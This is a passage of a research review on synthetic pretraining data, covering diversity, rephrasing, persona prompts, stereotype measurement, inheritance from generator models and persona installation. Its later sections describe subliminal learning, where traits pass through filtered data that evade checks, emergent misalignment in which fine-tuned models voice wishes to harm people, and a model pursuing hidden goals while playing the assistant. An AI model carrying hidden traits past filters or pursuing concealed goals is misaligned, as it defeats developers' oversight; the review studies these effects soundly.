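### Whether diversity matters more after fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues conclude that diversity in pretraining data affects accuracy more after fine-tuning than before it. Their results support this for the smaller model. Adding style and persona to the topic prompt raised its accuracy by 0.52 points before fine-tuning and 1.26 after. For the larger model, the gain fell slightly, from 1.67 points before fine-tuning to 1.44 after.

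The researchers also plotted accuracy against the cluster score and found a positive relationship for both model sizes, before and after fine-tuning. This does not establish that diversity caused the improvement, because the corpora also differed in format, generator and how often the researchers had to repeat them, any of which could affect accuracy.

### Generators and the share of synthetic text

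Chen and colleagues compared generators by having four models each produce about 5 billion tokens from the prompt with topic, style and persona, then training the smaller model on each set.

| Generator | Accuracy | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.86 | 52.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.22 | 52.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.23 | 52.36 |
| GPT-4o | 51.61 | 52.85 |
| A mixture of all four | 51.72 | 53.02 |

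Text from the stronger models was also more diverse by the cluster score, so their extra knowledge and variety could both explain the gains. The mixture beat GPT-4o alone by only 0.11 and 0.17 points. In principle, a mixture of generators could also widen the range of values, but only if the generators' values differ.

Finally, the researchers varied the weight of the synthetic text while keeping the 34 billion real tokens. Accuracy generally improved as they raised the weight from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens, about 37 per cent of the mix, but fell markedly above 34 billion, or half of the mix. They suggest that the additional synthetic text was redundant. The models were also trained on less human writing as the synthetic share rose, and this experiment cannot separate that effect from redundancy.

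### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, which distinguished between rephrased text and text that a generator writes from scratch. They trained more than 1,000 models on web text, rephrased text, generated textbooks and mixtures of these, and mainly compared the models' loss, or prediction error.

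Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. But with large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster. The best proportion depended on model size and the amount of data, and settled at around 30 per cent for rephrased text.

Models trained only on generated textbooks had notably higher loss on many kinds of text, especially when the amount of data was small. After only one round of training on generated text, mixtures containing textbooks also showed patterns that theories of model collapse predict. Rephrased text showed no such decline at the scales the researchers consider foreseeable.

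Rephrased text keeps some of the variety of its source pages, which could explain this difference. Loss is a broader measure than accuracy on eight tests, because a model that has never read angry forum posts will predict them badly, and this raises its loss. But a model could lose most of its minority opinions with little change in loss, as in the library example.

### One format at a time

Niklaus and colleagues examined rephrasing in more detail while preparing FinePhrase. In most of their experiments, Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, rewrote selected web pages using one prompt. The researchers mixed the rewritten pages with an equal amount of web text and trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. They averaged its scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics.

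| What the prompt asks for | Origin of the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A maths problem with its solution | New | 15.31 |
| A table with a question about it | New | 14.83 |
| Varied questions with answers | NVIDIA | 14.58 |
| A list of frequently asked questions | New | 14.45 |
| A tutorial | New | 14.30 |
| No rewriting: DCLM, a filtered web corpus | | 13.77 |
| A continuation in the same style | DatologyAI | 13.73 |
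| A planned rewrite by an "expert" | REWIRE | 13.72 |
| A condensed version | NVIDIA | 13.17 |
| A Wikipedia-style paraphrase | NVIDIA | 13.14 |
| A list of facts | NVIDIA | 13.11 |
| A summary | DatologyAI | 13.01 |
| A textbook-like passage | NVIDIA | 11.81 |

Neither of the two DatologyAI prompts, which come from BeyondWeb, beat the filtered web text. This does not test BeyondWeb as a whole, since a style that adds little by itself could still be useful in a mixture. Independent tests of DatologyAI's methods are particularly valuable because the company sells this kind of data.

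The best formats were all highly structured, and they improved some abilities but weakened others. With a different generator, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, by 18.72 points over DCLM. But it lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, from 9.25 to 7.66.

Mixing in web text recovered much of this everyday knowledge. Models trained on tutorials alone scored 12.32, compared with 14.30 for the half-and-half mixture. For maths problems, the difference was only 0.11. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the benefit to the linguistic variety of web pages, which the generator does not reproduce.

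The choice of web text to mix with the tutorials could matter more than the choice of pages to rewrite. Training on tutorials made from low-quality pages gave a score of 9.63 when the rest of the training data was also low-quality, and 12.99 when it was high-quality. The score was 14.30 when both the rewritten pages and the rest of the data were high-quality.

### When a generator is too consistent

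A larger generator did not help much. With the maths prompt, Gemma 3 1B produced better training text than the 27-billion-parameter version, whose text led to a score of 14.76. Model family mattered more. Text from SmolLM2, a small open model, led to an average score of 16.55 across the four new prompts, compared with 14.49 for Qwen3.

To explain this gap, Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 maths problems from each of the two models:

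| | Qwen3 1.7B | SmolLM2 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with the most common opening | 115 | 3 |
| Length in tokens | 100 to 2,600 | 4 to 4,000 |
| Followed the format or gave a complete solution | 100% | 68% |

Qwen3 was the more reliable generator, but its text was worse for training. The researchers call its repetitiveness "template collapse" and conclude that varied output matters more for pretraining than a consistent format.

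The evidence for this conclusion is limited, because the two generators differ in other ways. SmolLM2's developers had trained it specifically to rewrite text, which the researchers give as a likely reason for its advantage. Most of that advantage came from reading comprehension. A cleaner test would use one generator and vary only the openings and lengths of its texts, though this would still test variety in form rather than in opinions.

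### Personas for Indian languages

Of these studies, *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025) made the most direct use of personas. The team, at the Indian company Krutrim, generated about 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages.

About 7 per cent of the text that passed the filters came from prompts with a persona, and most of the rest came from prompts with a web page.

The researchers used personas from Persona Hub to generate 164 million English descriptions of people in India. They also derived 50,000 personas in Indian languages from Indian web pages. One describes a young programmer in Bangalore who trains intensely in the evenings after work. A prompt for deriving new personas from an existing one contains instructions to include details such as profession, age group, location and concerns, and to reflect the existing persona's perspective. As a result, five or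 ten new personas may share its outlook.

In a pilot study, the researchers compared personas with and without a source document. They measured how much of the resulting text their filters discarded for problems such as the wrong language, repetition or poor fluency.

| Prompt | Text discarded |
|---|---|
| Persona in an Indian language | 1.48% |
| Persona in English | 1.93% |
| English persona with a matching document | 3.50% |
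| English persona with a random document | 14.43% |

Manoj and colleagues attribute the high figure for random documents to inconsistent language and lower quality. Some text may also have been discarded because it was unusual rather than bad. One filter removes text to which a simple language model assigns low probability, which could include a street vendor's thoughts on company law. Such filters can therefore remove some of the variety that random pairing is meant to create.

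The training experiments compared synthetic text with web text, rather than synthetic text with and without personas. In the first experiment, the researchers continued training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, of which 30 per cent were in Indian languages. These came either from the web or from the synthetic corpus. The model trained on synthetic text did better on nine of 16 tests, worse on six and equally well on one. On the six tests in Indian languages, it did better on two, worse on three and equally well on one.

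In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model from scratch on 15 billion tokens of Indian-language web text. They then continued training it either on three more passes over the same text or on synthetic text. The model given synthetic text scored higher on five of six tests, but by less than one percentage point each time. Both models scored close to chance, for example 50.9 and 51.2 per cent on a test with two options, so the result is weak evidence of how useful the synthetic text was.

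### Stereotypes in the source and the synthetic text

Manoj and colleagues also measured stereotypes in the text, which comes closer to measuring values than anything in the other studies. They trained word embeddings on their Hindi texts and applied the Word Embedding Association Test. For each word w in two groups, the test calculates s(w), the word's average similarity to one set of attribute words (such as unpleasant words) minus its average similarity to another (such as pleasant words). The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average s(w), divided by the standard deviation of s(w) across all words in both groups.

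If one group averages 0.08 and the other −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size is 1.2. An effect size of zero means no difference between the groups, and a higher value means a stronger stereotype. The table compares text written from personas with the six other kinds of text.

| Stereotype | Persona text | Lowest of the others | Highest of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.73 |
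| Caste | 1.09 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gender and careers | 1.15 | 0.92 | 1.58 |
| Skin colour | 1.11 | 0.89 | 1.51 |
| Region | 0.63 | −0.13 | 0.49 |

The persona texts had the weakest religious stereotypes of the seven kinds of text but the strongest stereotypes about caste and region, so personas did not reduce stereotypes in general. The comparison does not isolate the effect of personas, because the kinds of text also cover different subjects.

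Stereotypes were weaker in the synthetic text than in its source pages. The effect size fell from 1.43 to 1.14 for religion, from 1.11 to 0.71 for caste and from 1.46 to 1.29 for skin colour. The researchers also replaced a small number of biased passages with ones that reversed the stereotype, which reduced the effect size for religion from 1.34 to 1.29.

Weaker stereotypes are desirable, but this result also shows that a generator can change the attitudes in a text while rewriting it. The test measures average associations, not their spread. If some source pages are hostile to a group and others are friendly, a generator could reduce the average hostility by correcting only the hostile pages, or by making every page neutral, which would also remove the friendly views. The researchers measured stereotypes in the text but not in the models they trained on it.

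### Why the studies disagree about diversity

The studies vary different things under the name of diversity, and none varies personas alone when training models.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Role of personas | Measurements besides test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Topics, styles, audiences, generators and share of synthetic text | Readers, added to varied topics and styles | Cluster score of the text |
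| Kang and colleagues | Kind of text, its share, amount of data and model size | Not a factor in the comparison | Loss |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Prompt, generator, source pages and web text in the mixture | Not varied | Openings and lengths of generated texts |
| Manoj and colleagues | Web or synthetic text in training; personas and documents in generation | Not separated from other synthetic text in training | Stereotypes in the text |

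The studies disagree most clearly about whether stronger or larger generators produce better data. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models wrote more diverse and more useful text. Niklaus and colleagues found no general benefit from generators above 1 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues found that those larger than about 8 billion did not necessarily produce better data. Differences in the task probably explain part of the disagreement. A generator that writes about a topic from memory has to supply the facts and the variety itself, whereas one that rewrites a page can take both from the page.

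The value of mixing formats is also uncertain. Adding styles helped in Chen and colleagues' experiments. But in those of Niklaus and colleagues, NVIDIA's question-and-answer prompt scored 14.58 by itself, while NVIDIA's published corpus, which combines all five of its prompts, scored 13.54. The two corpora differ in more than the number of formats, so this comparison only suggests that adding a weak format may lower the score more than the extra variety raises it.

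Researchers agree more about keeping some human text. Chen and colleagues got their best results with about 37 per cent synthetic text, and Kang and colleagues with about 30 per cent. Niklaus and colleagues got better results with half synthetic text than with synthetic text alone. All three groups judged their mixtures by accuracy or loss, and a different proportion might be best for preserving a range of opinions.

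### An experiment on values

None of these studies pretrained matched models on corpora with narrower and wider ranges of values and then compared the models' value profiles. No other published pretraining study appears to have done so either. Such an experiment would need to vary wording and values separately, for example with four corpora on the same questions:

| Corpus | Wording | Positions on each question |
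|---|---|---|
| A | One style | One side |
| B | Many styles | One side |
| C | One style | Both sides |
| D | Many styles | Both sides |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of varied wording, and comparing A with C would show the effect of varied values. For C and D, the researchers would have to write the positions into the prompts and then check that the finished texts express them.

The share of synthetic text limits how large an effect can be expected from these experiments. Suppose 70 per cent of human-written texts about library fines support them, and 30 per cent of all texts on the subject are synthetic. If every synthetic text supports fines, overall support is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 79 per cent. If the synthetic texts are evenly split, it is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 64 per cent. If models trained on the two corpora reproduced these proportions, their rates of support for fines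 would differ by 15 percentage points, and the entropy of their answers would be 0.74 bits in the first case and 0.94 in the second.

With a synthetic share of 7 per cent, the difference would be only 3.5 points, which a test with few questions could easily miss. The researchers would also need to test the models before and after post-training, which might shrink or remove a difference between two base models.

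## Training experiments on what a model inherits from its generator

Several fine-tuning studies give indirect evidence of how a generator's values affect a model trained on its text. In these studies, researchers train one model (the student) on text from the generator (the teacher) and check whether the student's biases or preferences change.

### Three routes

Suppose a generator favours library fines. Its view could reach a student by three routes:

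- **Stated opinions.** In an essay on libraries, the generator writes, "Late readers should pay, because someone else is waiting."
- **Selection.** In a maths problem, it has the income from fines buy 40 new books. The problem states no opinion. But if fines pay for books in hundreds of problems and drive a family away in none, a student may learn to associate fines with good results.
- **Hidden traces.** Asked to continue a list of numbers, it writes "418, 92, 655". The numbers have nothing to do with libraries, but their statistical pattern might still make a student more favourable to fines.

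A developer can find stated opinions with a classifier and detect selection by counting the stories' outcomes, but neither check would find a hidden trace.

Models can learn a stated preference from ordinary prose. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, had an Alibaba model write documents that present the bear as the animal people love most. Small models trained on these documents acquired the preference, and first-person statements instilled it more strongly than third-person ones. If the same is true of opinions, text in a persona's voice may influence a student model more than an encyclopedia-style rewrite would.

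The effect of selection is harder to isolate. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, generated documents that show organisations getting better results when they consider animal welfare, but that don't tell the reader to care about animals. A model trained on about 3,000 of these documents scored 77 per cent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. But the first model was trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The prompt used to generate the documents also included the claim that well-trained AI systems develop empathy for non-human beings, so some of the documents probably stated opinions too.

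### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, gave the name subliminal learning to transfer through hidden traces. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Give a teacher a preference, for example with the instruction "You love owls."
2. Ask it to continue short sequences of numbers.
3. Filter the output to remove any explicit reference to the animal.
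4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, starting from the same base model as the teacher.

According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), the student then names owls when asked about animals and brings them up in answers to everyday questions.

Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the parameters that teacher and student share at the start. A toy model with two parameters, a and b, can illustrate the theory. The numbers it writes depend on a + b, and its liking for owls depends on b. Teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. Raising the teacher's b to 1 makes it like owls, but also raises its number output to 1. The student is then trained to match that output. Gradient descent, the usual training method, raises the student's a and b equally until they add up to 1, so both end at 0.5. The student ends up with half of the teacher's liking for owls,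 although it was trained only on numbers.

A student with different starting parameters may use a and b differently. If its number output depends only on a, training raises a to 1 and leaves b at 0, and the student gains no interest in owls.

The same argument applies to larger models if the teacher differs from the student by a small change d in the parameters. Let the matrix J describe how the number outputs respond to each parameter. With squared error as the loss, one small training step moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJd. The dot product of this step with d is proportional to |Jd|², which cannot be negative. The step therefore cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data is about. The argument does not guarantee this if the teacher and student have different starting points.

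### Whether teacher and student must share a base model

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting parameters, which suggested that a shared starting point might be necessary. Tang and colleagues tested this on Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models. They trained teacher models to favour an animal, then trained student models on the teachers' filtered number sequences. Control students were trained on numbers written by a model without the preference.

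The table shows the share of students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median gain among those students only.

| Models | Difference between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | None | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
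| Pythia | Both of these | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | None | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Pretraining corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Starting parameters | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Both of these | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia, two sizes | Size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | Architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every kind of pairing, so it does not require a shared base model, but it was much rarer and usually much weaker without one. A few students gained far more than the median, up to 61 points in Pythia models that differed in both starting parameters and data order. The strongest results across Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

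*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the weaker transfer. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers can add to push its answers towards a trait. On this account, the student learns such a vector from the teacher's text. Parts of the vector are specific to one model, so they help predict that model's text more reliably than another's.

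The trace also lies in different features of the numbers for different models. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across the responses of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, transfer fell sharply, which suggests that the order mattered. Tang and colleagues drew random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer with a Pythia teacher, but 5 to 36 per cent with OLMo. A filter designed for one model might therefore miss the trace in another.

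These results do not easily extend from animals to values. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), prompting the teacher to have a preference produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and the more complex opinion that AI is superior to humans did not transfer. Transfer can also be imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for cities, animals and colours, and found that preferences similar to the teacher's also strengthened in the student, often more than the teacher's preference itself did.

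Number lists are also a poor stand-in for a pretraining corpus, which is mostly prose. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. Prose leaves more room for a teacher's preferences to affect its choice of subject. A teacher that prefers owls might write more about forests at night without mentioning an owl.

### What students learn from ordinary answers

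In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) studied what a student model inherits from a teacher that hasn't been given a special trait. They had Llama 2 7B and Mixtral-8x7B each answer 52,000 everyday instructions. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mixtral on each set of answers, which gave six pairs of teacher and student. They call the resulting changes passive inheritance.

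The students changed considerably, but not always towards their teachers. Llama 2 13B's bias score for disability rose from 7.71 to 13.88 per cent after training on Llama 2 7B's answers. Some students became less biased after learning from a teacher more biased than they were. The student's average answer length more than doubled both when Llama 2 7B learned from Mixtral and when Mixtral learned from Llama 2 7B. Copying the teacher can't easily explain both increases.

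Toxicity rose by at least 8 per cent in five of the six students. The teachers may have contributed little to this rise, because earlier work found that fine-tuning on harmless instructions can undo a model's safety training.

When the researchers asked models to choose the better of two answers, students agreed more often with the model that had written their training data, by up to 13.2 per cent. Mixtral's preference for answers from Llama-based models rose by 4.4 percentage points after it learned from Llama 2 7B, and its agreement with human judges fell by 9.9 points. This shift towards the teacher's judgements is the study's most relevant result for homogenisation, because if several developers use the same generator, their models may come to prefer similar answers even when their bias scores change in different directions.

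### Bias over repeated rounds

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) followed one bias over five rounds of training on synthetic text. They started with 27,752 human-written biographies from the Bias in Bios collection, divided equally among 28 occupations and labelled with each person's gender and occupation. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Alibaba model with half a billion parameters, on these biographies, then had it write new ones for the next round.

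In recursive training, a single model kept training on its own latest output. In iterative training, the latest model generated the training text, but each new model started from the same point. Both methods generated text in two ways. With seeds, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so about half of the text was machine-written. With examples, it read three real biographies and wrote a whole new one.

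To measure bias, the researchers had each model read real biographies and choose between the correct occupation and a related one, such as nurse and physician. If mₖ is the percentage of men in occupation k that the model classifies correctly and fₖ the percentage of women, the gap is

√( (1/28) Σ (mₖ − fₖ)² )

Squaring prevents opposite biases from cancelling out. For two occupations with differences of −20 and +10 points, the gap is √((400 + 100) / 2), or 15.8 points.

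| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | not reported |
| Recursive, with seeds | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Recursive, with examples | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Iterative, with seeds | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
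| Iterative, with examples | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |

The gap grew by 2.7 to 4.3 points in the first round under all four synthetic conditions, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 1.6 points. This supports the researchers' main claim that bias can rise before there are strong signs of model collapse. Lexical diversity also changed little for most occupations during recursive training with seeds, so a developer who monitored only wording could miss the growing bias.

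In the human-only control, the MMLU score fell from 42.1 to 34.6 per cent after four rounds of training on human biographies. It fell to 33.8 per cent after four rounds of recursive training with seeds. Most of the lost knowledge therefore seems to come from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, but the gap grew only with synthetic text.

In recursive training with examples, the gap returned almost to its starting value. But by the fifth round, the model scored 24.6 per cent on MMLU, about what guessing among four options would give, and identified occupations less accurately. The smaller gap therefore more likely reflects a general decline than a recovery.

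Perplexity improved in most conditions, but the researchers measured it on each round's training text. Perplexity on that text falls as the model's biographies become more predictable, so the improvement does not show that the model became better at predicting human writing.

The results for single occupations vary widely. At the start, the model recognised female nurses about 9 points more often than male ones. After five rounds of recursive training with seeds, the difference was 43 points. In iterative training with seeds, it reached 49 points in the fourth round and fell to 12 in the fifth. The tables give no error ranges, so the general rise above the human-only control is better evidence than the result for any one occupation.

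### One generator or several

Developers could try to limit what a student inherits by using several teachers. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The experiment started with about 13,500 questions from Dolly, a dataset with human-written answers. One training set kept those answers, one replaced them with answers from a single Llama model, and one divided the questions equally among four models, including Llama.

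The table gives the main results for the 8-billion-parameter student with teachers of similar size. The second column is the original Llama model's perplexity on the student's answers, which is low when the answers are close to what that model would have written. The last column is the student's preference for Llama's summaries of news articles over those of other models, where zero means no preference.

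| Student's training text | Perplexity on human answers | Original model's perplexity on the student's answers | Lexical diversity within answers | Semantic diversity | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.33 | 1.30 | 75.12 | 0.955 | 0.258 |
| One generator | 11.04 | 1.26 | 73.08 | 0.957 | 0.193 |
| Four generators | 6.88 | 1.38 | 75.49 | 0.953 | 0.159 |
| Human answers | 4.34 | 2.68 | 76.55 | 0.968 | −0.013 |

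Training on text from one generator narrowed the student's output and made human answers harder for it to predict. Training on text from four generators reversed both effects, but training on human answers widened the output much more. The student trained on human answers had an advantage in predicting them because the test answers came from the same dataset.

The students did not differ significantly in semantic diversity, measured from embeddings. Using several generators made the answers more varied in wording and style but had no clear effect on their meaning. However, embeddings are a poor guide to whether answers disagree.

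Self-preference fell after every kind of training and disappeared when the training used human answers. Even then, the larger student still somewhat preferred Llama's summaries. The bias was much smaller or absent when the students rated each summary separately instead of choosing between two, so it depends partly on how researchers ask the question.

Human answers also weakened a value that developers had deliberately trained into the model. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, the smaller student's responses to harmful questions averaged 1.18 before training, 1.21 after training on output from four generators and 3.11 after training on human answers. A wider range of writing can therefore come with weaker refusals.

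The experiment varied the generators' model families along with their number. The single generator was always a Llama model, like the student, whereas three-quarters of the mixed answers came from other families. A student trained only on answers from Alibaba's Qwen might have improved as much as one trained on answers from all four. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of diversity from that of other differences between the sources.

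### When several generators share an opinion

As with personas, the benefit for values depends on how much the generators disagree. The table applies the formula H(X) = H(X|K) + I(X;K) to texts about library fines, with K as the generator instead of the persona.

| Share of each generator's texts that support fines | Overall support | Total spread, in bits | Contribution of differences between generators |
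|---|---|---|---|
| One generator: 90% | 90% | 0.469 | 0 |
| Four generators: 95%, 90%, 90%, 85% | 90% | 0.469 | 0.010 |
| Four generators: 90%, 90%, 90%, 30% | 75% | 0.811 | 0.239 |

Four generators that express similar opinions produce the same overall split as one, although their texts may differ widely in length, vocabulary and format. Replacing one of them with a generator that usually produces texts against fines raises the share of such texts from 10 to 25 per cent. A developer would therefore need to compare generators' value profiles before choosing several, since models from different companies may express much the same opinions.

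### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The experiments on inheritance differ from pretraining in scale and in the share of machine-written text.

| Study | Students | Training text | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, number experiments | 160 million to 1 billion parameters | Number sequences | All, apart from the prompts |
| Shimabucoro and colleagues | Llama 2 7B and 13B, Mixtral-8x7B | Answers to 52,000 instructions | All |
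| Proskurina and colleagues | 0.5 billion parameters | About 27,700 biographies per round | About half with seeds, all with examples |
| Schaffelder and Gatt | 8 billion and 70 billion parameters | About 13,500 answers | All, except in the human control |

Only Proskurina and colleagues used continued pretraining, and their sample of human biographies has two million tokens. By comparison, 23 per cent of Solar Open's 19.7 trillion training tokens were synthetic. A smaller share of synthetic text probably weakens inheritance, but a pretraining run contains far more synthetic text in total, and the model is still forming its associations. Schaffelder and Gatt also trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have reduced how much their student models changed.

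Hidden traces seem less likely to matter in pretraining than stated opinions or selection. Developers often use another company's model as the generator, as NVIDIA does with Qwen3, and transfer through number sequences was weak between different architectures. Stated opinions and selection can affect any student that learns from the meaning of the text. Hidden traces could matter more when a developer uses an earlier version of a model to write training text for the next one.

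A model could inherit more from its generator when the synthetic text comes late in pretraining. In Tang and colleagues' number experiments, Pythia models became much better at picking up a teacher's preference at that stage, which is also when Solar Open's developers added most of their synthetic text. But the teachers in that comparison were checkpoints from the same training run as the students, so the pattern may not apply to text from an unrelated generator.

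Post-training could weaken what a base model inherits. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, the advantage from the animal-welfare documents disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instructions. Those documents made up a small, separate training stage, so values that appear in a large share of a pretraining corpus might last longer.

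## Pretraining experiments that install one chosen persona

A generator can change a model's values without its developers intending it. Some researchers now change them deliberately by choosing a set of values and adding text that expresses it to the training data. Their experiments give the most direct evidence of how values in synthetic text affect a model, although they aim to install one set of values rather than preserve many.

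### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), sets out much of the theory behind this work. It claims that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the assistant persona. Marks and colleagues credit earlier writers with the idea and mainly collect the evidence for it.

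A strict version of the theory treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking, so that

P(persona | answer) ∝ P(answer | persona) × P(persona)

Suppose a model gives 90 per cent probability to an honest programmer and 10 per cent to a malicious one. When a user asks for ordinary code, the honest programmer writes insecure code 1 per cent of the time and the malicious one 50 per cent of the time. After one training example of insecure code, the probability of the malicious programmer rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 85 per cent. The model should then give more malicious answers on other subjects too.

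Researchers have observed this effect and call it emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also produced statements about wanting to harm people. This broader misalignment disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. In the example, if both programmers write insecure code on request 90 per cent of the time, the code is no evidence of who wrote it, so the probability that the malicious programmer did stays at 10 per cent.

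Evidence from inside the models also supports the claim that post-training draws on existing personas. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, a pattern of internal activity that strongly controls emergent misalignment also appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Another study found a direction in models' internal activity that separates assistant-like characters from others. This direction already exists in the base models. However, Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence in favour of this claim.

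They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. At one extreme, the model is a neutral simulator and all goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the model has goals of its own and plays the assistant only to achieve them. Between these, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas, for example to whichever keeps a user talking. The theory could also become less accurate as developers expand post-training, because a model may learn more behaviour that no persona in the corpus had.

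Some of the theory's predictions are hard to test. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no and then corrected itself. Few people would do this. Marks and colleagues attribute it to the model's limited ability to portray a consistent character, and they may be right. But if this explanation can cover any unhumanlike behaviour, little behaviour could count against the theory.

### How Synthetic Persona Pretraining works

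If post-training mostly selects from existing personas, developers could write the one they want into the pretraining text. Minder and colleagues do this with the inserted first-person comments described at the start, which they call reflections. Their method has five steps:

1. Write a constitution, a list of numbered articles that state the persona's values. In a preliminary version of the work, the articles covered six areas, including honesty, wellbeing and the use of power.
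2. Choose the documents. A classifier gave each document in a corpus of 500 billion tokens a score for harmfulness from 0 to 5. The researchers selected every document with a score of at least 3, which made up 5.5 per cent of the tokens, and an equal amount of other text. This gave 51.4 million documents.
3. Generate and insert the reflections, as described earlier. The generator, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, followed a set of writing guidelines and cited any relevant articles.
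4. Pretrain the model on the documents and the reflections. The model learns to predict both, but not the marker token that precedes each reflection. It therefore learns what the persona writes after the marker without learning to produce the marker itself.
5. Post-train the model on 300,000 short conversations. The same generator wrote the answers, again from the constitution, so they resemble the reflections. The researchers call this step persona binding, because it attaches the installed persona to the role of assistant.

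The installed persona is a corpus persona in the full sense because its voice and principles recur in millions of documents on unrelated subjects.

To separate the effect of the reflections from that of their timing, the researchers trained five versions of the model and gave them all the same post-training:

| Version | Where the reflections appear |
|---|---|
| Standard | Nowhere |
| Filtered | Nowhere, and the model does not learn from the harmful documents |
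| Early | Throughout pretraining |
| Late | In midtraining only |
| Early and late | Throughout pretraining, and again in midtraining |

The early and late versions learn from the same documents and reflections, so the comparison of timing has unusually few confounds. The late version processes the selected documents twice, but the second time only as context for the reflections.

The filtered version is a weaker test because the classifier was imprecise. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 check a sample of documents, and it confirmed only about 3 per cent of the classifier's top scores. Much of the "harmful" text may therefore have been milder than its score indicated.

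### Effects on values

The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. The researchers first tested how well the models followed the constitution, using multiple-choice questions where only one of the four options complied with it. The two versions with early reflections did best, especially on the harder questions. Adding the reflections only in midtraining had a minimal effect.

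The early reflections also changed the models' value profiles on the two-option dilemmas in AIRiskDilemmas. Both versions with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest among the 16 values, while the other three put learning and creativity first. The profiles of the two early-reflection versions also correlated strongly with those of much larger assistants that developers had already trained to be safe. The researchers count this as a success, but it also means the persona made the models' values more like those of existing assistants.

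Some of the dilemmas include a risky option, such as hiding fabricated results in a drug trial. The table shows, for two scales, how many percentage points better the early version did than the late one.

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in unseen dilemmas | about 4 | 19 |
| Harder questions on the constitution | about 7 | 14 |

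The early version's advantage over the standard version on risky choices also grew, from about 2 points to 18. Training never targeted these dilemmas, so this is evidence that the model learned something more general than the constitution's wording.

The growth with scale is less certain because it rests on only two model sizes. The larger model was also trained on more text per parameter (about 167 tokens, compared with 59), so the comparison cannot separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of text. At the smaller scale, all versions made risky choices at similar rates and ranked the values much as the larger standard model did, so the 4-point gap there may mean little.

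### Whether the assistant takes on the persona

The benefit depends heavily on post-training. When the researchers used the original answers from public datasets instead of the rewritten ones, the early version lost its advantage on risky choices. How well the model followed the constitution depended much less on whether the answers were rewritten. A developer who installs a persona but uses someone else's post-training data could therefore lose part of the effect.

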